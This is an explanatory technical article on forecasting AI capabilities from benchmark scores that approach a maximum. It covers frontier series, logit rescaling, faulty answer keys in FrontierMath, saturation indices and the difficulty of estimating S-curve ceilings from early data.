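# Forecasting AI capability from benchmark scores that have a maximum

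## Why capability scores are extrapolated and why they run out

Many forecasts of what future AI systems will be able to do, and when, start from benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is the percentage of items it gets right. Forecasters can plot the scores of successive models against their release dates and extend the trend into the future. But no score can pass 100%, and the best models now come close to that limit within a few years of a benchmark's publication, sometimes within months.

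Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, a mathematics benchmark from a research group that tracks AI progress, is a typical case. Its 45 questions come from three practice exams that students in an olympiad training programme wrote to imitate an American school competition. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has about a one in a thousand chance of being right. A second AI model compares each final answer with the correct one and marks it right or wrong. Each question is worth 2.2 percentage points, but published scores can fall between multiples of 2.2 because Epoch AI runs most models 16 times and averages the results.

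### From single scores to a frontier series

A frontier series records the best score that any model has reached up to each date. To build one, a forecaster sorts the models by release date and keeps only those that beat every earlier score, so the series never falls. In Epoch AI's mock exam results, the series includes OpenAI's o1-mini, which was released on 12 September 2024 and scored 47%. It excludes OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out the same day and scored 31%, and DeepSeek-V3, which came out three months later and scored 16%. The series covers only models that outsiders can test, so a stronger model inside a company would be missing from it.

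Most of the work is making the scores comparable. On the mock exam, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% in its basic mode and 58% when allowed to reason at length before answering. Developers and outside testers can also report different scores for the same model. Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, and attributed the gap to differences in test settings. That gap seems unusual, since most developers' GPQA scores agreed closely with Epoch AI's own runs when it compared them.

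The software around a model can matter more than who runs the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out for itself. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the model scored 62.7% under the standard set-up. EconoTimes (2026) reported that the foundation recorded 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own software. A forecaster who mixed the two set-ups in one series could record a 37-point jump even though the model had not changed.

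The forecaster also has to decide which systems to count. ARC Prize reported that in 2025 the best entry in its public competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, at $0.20 a task, while the best commercial model scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task. Each is a legitimate frontier for its budget, but they will give different forecasts.

### Extending the series directly

Direct extrapolation forecasts a capability measure from its own past values. The main alternative is to relate scores to the computing power used to train each model, and then forecast computing power. Outsiders often lack the figures this requires; Epoch AI has estimates of training compute for only some of the models it tests. Direct extrapolation needs only dates and scores. It also forecasts the outcome the forecaster cares about, whereas a compute forecast still has to be converted into abilities.

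Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, for example, combines models' scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. The first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. After that, the highest score on the index rose in a straight line, by 14 points a year, which makes the trend easy to extrapolate.

Extending a straight line takes no account of what drives progress, though, so it can't predict a change in those causes. Epoch AI found that growth in the best index score had sped up by 90% in April 2024, which a line through the previous two years would have missed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a more recent case. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI agents can do. In January 2026 the best model on METR's software tasks succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours.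 That task length had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace was the true one. In February the next model reached about 12 hours, and by early March she was guessing more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

The second attraction also has a limit, because a score is still a stand-in for the outcome of interest, though a closer one than a count of computer chips. Understanding AI points out that most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, and much human work is none of these.

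### One benchmark from 1% to 91%

The full frontier series for the mock exam, from the results that Epoch AI published, runs as follows.

| Release date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 1% |
| 11 July 2023 | Claude 2 | 3% |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 5% |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 7% |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B | 10% |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 47% |
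| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 73% |
| 31 January 2025 | o3-mini | 77% |
| 9 April 2025 | Grok-3 mini | 78% |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 84% |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 91% |

A straight line drawn in July 2024 from GPT-4's 1% to Llama's 10% would have predicted a score of 17% for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 91%. A line drawn in December 2024 through the steep middle of the series, where scores rose from 47% to 73% in 96 days, would have passed 100% in late March 2025 and reached 136% by GPT-5's release. Extended backwards, the same line is below zero for all dates before late March 2024, although GPT-4 had scored 1% a year earlier. Even the shallower line from the first point to the last passes 100% in early November 2025, three months after the series ends.

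Benchmark scores level off partly because a test has a limited number of items. A score rises quickly while many items are just beyond what the best models can do. Once models have solved most of them, an equal improvement in the model adds fewer points, because fewer remain. Extending a straight line from the middle of the curve wrongly projects the fastest gains forward indefinitely.

Newer benchmarks can approach their maximum score faster. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. Another year at the same rate would put the score at 158%, above the 100% maximum.

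### The logit

One standard repair is to change the scale before drawing the line. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. For a score p, written as a fraction between 0 and 1:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

- At 50% the odds are 1 to 1, and the logit is ln 1 = 0.
- At 90% the odds are 9 to 1, and the logit is ln 9 ≈ 2.20.
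- At 99% the odds are 99 to 1, and the logit is ln 99 ≈ 4.60.

The 9 points from 90% to 99% therefore cover slightly more of the logit scale than the 40 points from 50% to 90%. This fits the intuition that cutting errors from one in ten to one in a hundred is a large improvement. The logit has no upper limit, so a line on this scale can rise indefinitely and still convert back to a score below 100%. (On the original scale the line becomes an S-shaped logistic curve.)

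From the same two late-2024 points, the method predicts about 97.6% for August 2025. Unlike 136%, that is a possible score, but it is still well above the 91% that GPT-5 reached. The transformation is also very sensitive near the top. On a 45-item test, going from 22 right answers to 23 raises the logit by 0.09, while going from 43 to 44 raises it by 0.72, eight times as much. A perfect score has an infinite logit. If the answer key contains mistakes, even a perfect model would score below 100%, but the formula still assumes a limit of 100%.

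### A stalled model or an exhausted test

A frontier series can go flat because the models have stopped improving or because the test has no items left that could show an improvement. Both produce the same flat line, so it is impossible to tell from the series alone which has happened.

Flat scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, are misleading because models kept improving at harder mathematics. In Epoch AI's results, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K in March 2023, and GPT-4o mini scored 91% in July 2024. On the mock exam, the same two models scored 1% and 7%, and two months later o1-mini scored 47%. Scores on the mock exam then began to flatten too. They rose by only 7 points from o3 to GPT-5, from 84% to 91%, while the same two models' scores on FrontierMath, a set of much harder mathematics problems, rose from 10% to 27%. A forecaster who suspects a stall needs a second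 test of the same kind of skill, with hard items still unsolved. If scores are flat there too, a real slowdown becomes the better explanation.

Benchmarks quickly become exhausted, or saturated. Epoch AI estimates that this usually takes one to three years, though its staff later said months for most benchmarks and a year or two for very good ones. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declared GPQA saturated in May 2026, along with many other text-only tests in science, mathematics and coding. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, now lists GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and MMLU-Pro as legacy tests on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. In October 2026 it released a new version of its main index, nine months after the previous one. It replaced several tests, removed saturated questions from another, and launched a separate index to track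 progress on one continuous scale (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Such revisions keep the ranking useful, but they interrupt the series of scores that a forecaster would want to extend.

### What evaluators lose when models stop failing

When models reach a benchmark's maximum score, evaluators also lose evidence about safety. If a model cannot do tasks that are easier than some dangerous activity, an evaluator can argue that it cannot do the dangerous activity either. AI developers' safety policies rest partly on such arguments, which put an upper bound on what a model can do. In early 2026, some evaluators began to warn that they were running out of tests that models fail. If a model passes every available test, the tests no longer help evaluators decide whether it is dangerous.

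METR's task suite had reached this point. It contained 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures left, the 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would have been hardly any advance on the previous model, and the upper end more than a full working week. Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact. Extrapolations start from the newest point, which saturation makes the least certain in the series. Anthropic had a similar problem when it released Opus 4.6. The model had maxed out the tests that ruled out a higher risk level for earlier models, so the company relied instead on a survey of 16 of its own researchers.

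When models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, researchers write harder ones. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of specialist work, from chip design to law, on which the best model scored 12%. Epoch AI sees plenty of room for harder tests in visual tasks, long projects, work that is hard to grade and problems that no human has solved. But such tests take more work to make. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new tasks that take a person 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work before any model was tested. Models may also approach the new maximum quickly, as scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in a year.

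A low score was also a less reliable upper bound on capability than it looked. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly until the company let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. An evaluator who took the first score as the model's limit would have mistaken a limit of the set-up for a limit of the model. So the early-2026 warning seems right about the fixed tests of that time but too strong as a claim about testing in general. Evaluators can still find failures, though this takes increasing resources, and a failure is evidence of a limit only after a serious attempt to get the model to succeed. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), raises the same concern in the rest of its title, which says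 these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Forecasters have tried three ways to deal with a benchmark's maximum score. They can fit a curve that levels off, which keeps every forecast below 100%, but they can't use it to forecast abilities beyond the benchmark's hardest item. They can link benchmarks together, using the scores of models tested on both an old benchmark and its harder successor to convert between the two scales. Or they can switch to a measure with no fixed maximum, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, though they still need tasks that are long enough.

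## Finding a benchmark's real floor and ceiling

Every benchmark nominally runs from 0 to 100%, but the range scores can really reach is often narrower. Guessing earns some marks, which puts the floor above zero, and mistakes in the answer key put the ceiling below 100%. A forecaster should set both limits before fitting a curve, because they determine where it levels off.

### Rescaling a score

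Take a test with four options per question. A model that knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest will score, on average, k + (1 − k) × 0.25. Solving for k gives (score − 0.25) / 0.75, so a score of 55% corresponds to knowing 40% of the answers. A lowered ceiling shrinks the range from the other end, and one formula covers both:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

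Scores can be rescaled so that a model that only guesses gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25% on average, a raw score of 55% becomes 0.30 / 0.75, or 40%. If faulty items lowered the test's ceiling to 95%, the same score would become 0.30 / 0.70, or 43%. Epoch AI adjusts for both the floor and the ceiling before using scores in its Capabilities Index, though it can adjust the ceiling only for benchmarks whose error rate it knows.

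The guessing correction is rough because models seldom guess blindly. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time. A weak model can also score below the floor by bad luck, in which case its rescaled score is negative and its logit is undefined. But these problems mostly affect old, weak models, and many newer benchmarks avoid them by requiring answers that nobody could guess by chance. Errors in the ceiling affect the newest and strongest models, whose scores matter most to a forecast.

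### How FrontierMath's ceiling fell to 57%

FrontierMath shows how wrong a careful estimate of the ceiling can be. The first version had 350 problems, ranging from undergraduate to research level. Epoch AI, which built it, estimated at release that 7% of the problems were faulty. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be safe. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

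The final count was higher still. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version of 12 June 2026 repaired 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and repaired 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. For the old version, Epoch AI now uses error rates of 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4, so the ceilings were about 57% and 60%. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that one public problem's statement contained a mistake, and several models had lost marks for correctly answering the problem as written.

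These ceilings change how to interpret the scores developers reported that spring. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 52.4% on Tiers 1–3. That is about halfway up the curve if the maximum is 100%, but it is 92% of a 57% ceiling. Adjusting for the ceiling raises the score in logits from 0.10 to 2.43.

Reruns on the repaired problems are a partial test of the rescaling. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, reports scores from a secondary leaderboard, so it is uncertain whether the settings match.

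| Model and tier | Old score | Old score, rescaled | Score on corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52.4% | 92% | 87.7% ± 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Tier 4 | 39.6% | 66% | 78.0% ± 6.5 |
| GPT-5.5, Tier 4 | 35.4% | 59% | 72.5% ± 7.1 |

The rescaled scores come much closer than the raw ones, but they are 4 points too high on Tiers 1–3 and 12 to 14 points too low on Tier 4. Gaps of this size could be due to chance, given how few sound problems the old Tier 4 had. They could also be systematic, because rescaling assumes that the faulty items, once repaired, are exactly as hard as the sound ones, which may not be true. Rerunning the models on a repaired test is better when possible. Epoch AI's own index uses only the corrected score when a model has scores on both versions.

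According to Digital Applied, the ranking of the models stayed much the same after the repair. So people who used FrontierMath only to compare models had little reason to notice that the ceiling was wrong.

### A lower bound from solved problems

Without an audit, a forecaster can still put a lower bound on the ceiling by counting the items that any model has ever solved. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled more than a hundred runs of various models on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and found that 165 of the 290 private problems had been solved at least once. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so almost none of these were lucky guesses, and the ceiling must be at least about 57%.

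Eight months later the audit also put it at 57%. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, since a model can match a wrong answer key by making the same mistake as the problem's author. Still, it suggests that models had already solved most of the sound problems at least once. Epoch AI had guessed that about 20% of FrontierMath was sound but out of reach for the models of the day. It based this on the slowing gains from repeated runs and on a test in which it drew ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another hundred attempts at each, all of which failed. But repeated failure can't distinguish a very hard problem from one with a wrong answer key, and at the time Epoch AI had no reason to suspect so many wrong keys.

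The same article repeated a projection that the best score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. No model could have scored that high on the original problems, but the top models scored about 87% on the corrected ones by June. A forecaster who checked the projection against the old scores would have concluded that progress was slower than projected, when it was faster.

The lower bound alone now establishes that the ceiling of the corrected Tier 4 is 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 98%, and LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists GPT-6.1 Sol at the top with 100%, which means that a model has matched every answer key.

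### What a wrong ceiling costs

Taking the logit of the rescaled score gives a compact formula:

logit = ln( (score − floor) / (ceiling − score) )

The ceiling affects a score's logit only through the gap between the two, so an error in the ceiling hardly matters until the score gets close to it. With a floor of zero, a score of 50% is 0 logits if the ceiling is 100% and 0.11 if it is 95%. But a score of 94% is 2.75 logits with a ceiling of 100% and 4.54 with a ceiling of 95%. If the frontier had been rising by two logits a year and the newest model scored 94%, that five-point error would misplace the model by almost eleven months of progress.

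The assumed ceiling also affects the slope. If the best score rises from 90% to 94% in a year, the gain is 0.55 logits with a ceiling of 100% and 1.65 logits with a ceiling of 95%. If two forecasters agree on every score but assume these different ceilings, one will project a trend three times as steep as the other's. Fitting the ceiling along with the rest of the curve is unreliable until the scores flatten, because earlier scores give little evidence of where they will level off.

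### Measurement error near the top

Even with the right ceiling, high scores measure ability poorly. If a model answers a share p of n items correctly, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). Converting to logits divides this by p(1 − p), which gives 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). On a test with 200 items:

| Score | Wrong answers | Standard error in points | Standard error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
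| 50% | 100 | 3.5 | 0.14 |
| 95% | 10 | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 2 | 0.7 | 0.71 |

The two right-hand columns move in opposite directions, so a chart of raw scores will show its tightest error bars at the top, where ability is most uncertain. At 99%, the estimate depends on just two wrong answers. The 94% score from the example above has the same weakness if the ceiling is 95%. Ten of the 200 items are then faulty, the model failed only two of the other 190, and its estimated ability of 4.54 logits has a standard error of 0.71.

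Ihle and Bynke, in *A benchmark is a sensor*, work out the same effect on the scale of Epoch AI's index, where the leading models of October 2026 score in the 160s. They treat a benchmark as an instrument that responds only within a certain range of ability. In their toy model,

score = σ( slope × (ability − difficulty) ) + noise

where σ is the logistic function, the inverse of the logit, and the noise has the same spread at every score. They estimate the noise from how far real scores fall from the fitted curve, then divide it by the steepness of the curve at the score in question. A model that scored 50% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 would get an ability of 161.6 ± 0.75. At 95% the estimate would be 176 ± 4. The error is about five times as large because the curve at 95% is about a fifth as steep as at its midpoint.

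Ihle and Bynke warn that constant noise is a poor assumption at the ends of the curve, where real scores scatter less. If the noise shrank according to the formula for counting items, the error would grow only 2.3-fold, as it does between 50% and 95% in the table above. So ±4 may be too wide an allowance for noise. But it doesn't allow for a wrong ceiling, which was probably the bigger problem here. The post dates from May 2026, before the corrected problems came out, so its curve presumably uses the old Tier 4, where no model could have come near 95%.

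GPT-6 Astra's later results provide a rough check on this. It scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 169 on the full index, 7 points below the toy model's estimate for a score of 95%. The problem sets differ, so the comparison is inexact, but the error is in the expected direction. A curve fitted to the old scores treats broken problems as hard ones, so it overestimates a model that solves nearly everything.

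### When a benchmark counts as saturated

Once the top scores differ by less than their measurement error, the benchmark can no longer rank the top models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the models bunch together well below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and better models may spread the scores out again. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC visual puzzle sets, as an example of a benchmark where this can happen. The definition doesn't use human-level scores, because models can pass the human average and still differ measurably from one another.

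Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. They compute the standard error as if a test of n items had only √n, to stop very large tests from dominating.

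Using the square root of the number of items instead of the full number has a large effect on the index. In OpenAI's table for GPT-5.5, the five best scores on the old FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 range from 43.8% to 52.4%. With √290, about 17, the index for these scores is 0.78, which is high. With all 290 problems, it is 0.01. When Akhtar and colleagues tested the full number of items, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of the five saturation classes. So the order is fairly trustworthy, but any count of saturated benchmarks is much less so.

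The index also leaves out half of the definition, which is how close models are to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues had no independent ceilings, so they used the best observed score instead, which the leading model always matches. The index therefore measures only how closely scores are bunched. On the old FrontierMath, scores bunched at around 50% would have looked like stagnation with half the test still unsolved, and only the audit showed that the models were close to the real ceiling.

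Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' model reports and highly cited papers. By their index, 29 show high or very high saturation. The share is already 43% among benchmarks less than two years old, and it is 55% among those more than five years old. In a regression on all the recorded features, age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

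Both results are weaker than they sound. The rise with age is not statistically significant on its own. Some of the association with the number of items comes from how the index is calculated, because a larger test has a smaller standard error, which lowers the index even if the scores stay the same.

Several popular safeguards made no reliable difference. Open-ended questions saturated about as much as multiple-choice ones, and template-generated questions saturated about as much as individually written ones. Multilingual tests seemed to hold up better than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average. Heavily cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for age. Keeping the test questions private didn't seem to help either, but the sample had only four private benchmarks, so the analysis could easily have missed a benefit. Benchmarks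 written by experts held up better at similar ages, though age differences between the groups make this comparison less certain.

### Checks before fitting

An audit should begin with the items that every strong model fails, since those are the most likely to have a wrong answer key. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a way to avoid rereading the whole test, which uses the pattern of right and wrong answers across models to flag suspicious questions for experts. On nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions turned out to be flawed. The same page gives an error rate of up to 5% for GSM8K, where scores levelled off at just over 90%. Some benchmarks may already have been audited, since Epoch AI launched a series of benchmark reviews in October 2026 (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Of the eight benchmarks in the batch that Mantell and Stewart describe, one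 passed, three had flaws and four provided too little information for a verdict.

Only items that could have changed the score count toward a benchmark's effective size. FrontierMath's corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, but Epoch AI publishes two of them and scores models on the other 41. GPT-6 Astra's 98% therefore corresponds to 40 right answers and one wrong, or 3.7 logits with a standard error of about 1. Technical failures can lower the ceiling for a single model. When Gemini 3 Pro took the old Tier 4, 3 of the 48 problems failed to run even after at least ten retries, and Epoch AI marked them wrong, so that run could not have scored above 94%.

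The next step is to check how the spread among the top models' scores compares with the standard error, and how close those scores are to the audited ceiling. If the scores are bunched just under the ceiling, they give only a lower bound on the models' ability, and a curve that treats them as exact measurements will flatten too early. If they are bunched far below the ceiling, that is better evidence of a real pause in progress.

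Finally, the scores need to come from comparable set-ups. Prompts and settings can shift a score, as on GPQA Diamond, and tools can let a system solve items it otherwise couldn't. In Epoch AI's pooled FrontierMath runs, the only system with web search solved 14 problems that no other system had. GPT-5 scored 25% under the original limit on how much text a model could process and 29% with ten times as much, though part of that gap may be noise. Epoch AI raised the limit for all models in November 2025, but reran only a selection of recent, high-performing ones. A series that crosses that date mixes scores from two set-ups, so the forecaster should either rerun the older models or start a new series.

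## Fitting an S-curve and testing what the data determine

After choosing a floor and a ceiling, forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve to the frontier series. For example, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, rescales the best scores to allow for guessing and fits an S-curve to them over time, with no terms for computing power or training data.

Epoch AI cites Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models and a 2024 study by Owen as earlier examples of using S-curve fits as a baseline. It adds that the method suits benchmarks whose scores have already reached the middle of the range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites Owen's study for the observation that scores follow a rough S when plotted against training compute as well as time.

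An S-curve can't exceed its ceiling, so it can't produce forecasts of 136%. But the scores seen so far may contain very little information about where the curve levels off.

### The logistic curve

The usual choice is the logistic curve:

s(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the score at time t, and three parameters fix the curve.

- L is the ceiling, which the score approaches but never reaches.
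- t0 is the midpoint, the date at which the score is half of L. The curve is steepest there.
- k is the growth rate. Early on, the score multiplies by exp(k) each year, which is about 4.5 for k = 1.5. At the midpoint it rises by kL/4 a year, or 37.5 points for k = 1.5 and a ceiling of 100%.

The curve comes from a simple rule of growth, which Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, use to explain why it is so hard to forecast with:

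rate of growth = k × s × (1 − s/L)

The factor k × s speeds up growth as the score rises, while the factor in brackets, called the damping term, slows it down. While s is small compared with L, the damping term is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential. The ceiling L appears only in the damping term, so early data contain plenty of information about k but almost none about L.

### Why early scores leave the ceiling open

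The algebra shows exactly what is missing. Far below the midpoint, exp(−k(t − t0)) is much larger than 1, so the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and

s(t) ≈ L·exp(k(t − t0)) = [L·exp(−k·t0)] × exp(kt)

Plotted on a logarithmic scale, this is a straight line. Its slope gives k and its height gives the product in square brackets. Those two quantities are identified, meaning that the data can determine them. L and t0 are not identified separately, because a lower ceiling with an earlier midpoint can give the same product. For example, halving L and moving t0 earlier by ln(2)/k does not change the line.

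With k = 1.5 per year, ln(2)/k is 0.46 years. A curve with a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint at year 3.00 should therefore start out like one with a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint at year 2.54.

| Year | L = 100%, t0 = 3.00 | L = 50%, t0 = 2.54 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.0 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 9.5% | 8.7% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 18.2% | 15.4% | 2.8 |
| 2.5 | 32.1% | 24.3% | 7.8 |
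| 3 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 5 | 95.3% | 48.8% | 46.5 |

For a year and a half the curves stay within a point of each other, even though one ends with the benchmark nearly solved and the other with it half solved. The small gap between them comes from the damping term (1 − s/L), which multiplies the exponential to give the exact score. At year 1.5, the first curve is about 10% below the exponential and the second about 17% below. To estimate L, a forecaster has to detect that difference through the noise in the scores.

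### When new scores separate the curves

On a test with 200 items, the standard error of a score near 18% is 2.7 points, so the gap is about one standard error at year 2 and about two and a half at year 2.5. A score from one more good model at year 2.5 would therefore seem to be enough to answer the question.

That comparison makes the task look too easy, because it holds the growth rate k at 1.5 for both curves. In a real fit k is free, and a different growth rate can compensate for a wrong ceiling. Profiling the ceiling allows for this. The forecaster fixes L at a trial value, refits k and t0, and records the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the fitted curve gives to the observed scores), then repeats this for other values of L. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022), a paper on growth models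 in biology, applies the standard cut-off, under which an approximate 95% confidence interval includes every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the highest.

Suppose the 100% curve in the table is the true one, the test has 200 items, and a new frontier score arrives every six months, exactly on the curve. By year 2.5 there are six scores, and the latest is 32%. If the forecaster fixes the ceiling at 50%, the best fit has a growth rate of about 1.8 and a midpoint at about year 2.26. This fit is within two points of all six scores, and the log-likelihood falls by only 0.4. Even a ceiling of 40%, eight points above the latest score, lowers the log-likelihood by only about 1.0. The 95% interval for the ceiling therefore runs from below 40% to 100%.

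Adding a seventh score, of 50% at year 3, rules out a ceiling of 50%, because assuming that ceiling now lowers the log-likelihood by about 3.7. A ceiling of 60% lowers it by about 1.4 and remains plausible. Scores have reached the true midpoint by then, but the data still don't determine whether they will stop at 60% or go on to 100%. Real frontier scores would leave an even wider range of possible ceilings, because models differ in ways that neither the curve nor the sampling error accounts for.

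Forecasters in other fields have come to similar conclusions. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, notes that some of them trust no estimate of the final level made before the curve's midpoint. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) estimates a logistic ceiling from data covering only the early and middle parts of the curve, and reports an extremely wide confidence region. The same data give good estimates of the growth rate and the starting value.

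Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, is more hopeful. He and a colleague ran tens of thousands of simulated logistic fits to measure their errors. He reports that if the data cover about half of the curve and each point is uncertain by about 10%, the fitted ceiling is uncertain by 20% at the 95% confidence level. In the example above, data from the same stage of the curve did not rule out a ceiling 40% too low. More points would narrow the interval, but a frontier series rarely has more than about ten. The 20% figure also applies only if growth is logistic, which nobody has established for benchmarks.

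Fits to incomplete data are also biased. According to Modis, every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as its constraints allow, and noisier data make this worse. He compensates by fitting several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling, but his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Sandberg and colleagues observe that early fits tend to put the midpoint close to the present. On a symmetric curve, this puts the ceiling at about twice the latest value. Forecasters who fitted bell curves to oil production have predicted an imminent global peak for decades. A July 2020 paper on COVID-19 put total worldwide infections at 14.12 million, and by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

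This bias is a reason to be wary of any fitted curve whose turning point is close to the present. For example, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data on time horizons, the lengths of the tasks that models can complete, and finds that the midpoint has already passed. However, METR's own *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had argued that a plateau is essentially impossible to predict before growth starts to level off.

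### Fixing the ceiling at 100%

A forecaster can avoid estimating the ceiling L by setting it to 100%, as an ordinary logit fit does. The logit of the score is then k(t − t0), a straight line in time with only two parameters to estimate. This gives narrower confidence intervals than estimating L, but the data are the same, so the extra certainty comes entirely from assuming L.

The 50% curve from the table shows how misleading the interval can be. If we convert its exact scores at years 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 to logits as if the ceiling were 100%, and fit a straight line, the R² is 0.9998. The line predicts a score of 94% at year 5, with a 95% interval from 92% to 95%, but the true score is 49%. The interval is narrow because it measures how closely the points follow the line, and all four scores are too low for the ceiling to pull them away from it noticeably.

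Sandberg and colleagues call this "spurious certainty". If the early data barely constrain the ceiling, choosing a family of curves in which early data determine the ceiling doesn't add the missing information. They construct a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half their ceiling. Even with unlimited perfect measurements below that point, a forecaster could not distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5.

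Outside knowledge can help estimate the ceiling. One simulation drew five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling, repeating this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. The improvement is less impressive than it looks because three of the five true values were smaller than the noise, and the prior for the ceiling was uniform from 0 to 2, so an estimate based on no data would have averaged exactly 1.

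Benchmarks have an advantage over epidemics and oil fields because auditing the answer key can establish L without curve fitting. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* caps its curves at a perfect score but acknowledges that faulty items may make that score unreachable. It says this should have little effect on the fit, since most of its data points lie well below any such limit.

That is fair for the part of the curve that the data cover, but forecasts of when AI will "solve" a benchmark concern the part near the top, where an error in the ceiling matters most. Even with the correct ceiling, the forecaster has to assume how the score approaches it.

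### Three curves that agree in the middle

The logistic is only one of many S-shaped curves. Two common alternatives are the cumulative normal curve, which adds up the area under a bell curve, and the Gompertz curve:

s(t) = L·exp(−exp(−k(t − t0)))

The normal curve is symmetric like the logistic but gets close to its ceiling sooner. The Gompertz curve rises quickly at first and then approaches its ceiling slowly. We can compare the three fairly by setting each ceiling to 100% and choosing parameters so that each curve takes two years to rise from 20% to 80%.

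| | Normal | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score one year before reaching 20% | 4.6% | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Score halfway through the two years | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Years from 80% to 95% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Years from 80% to 99% | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

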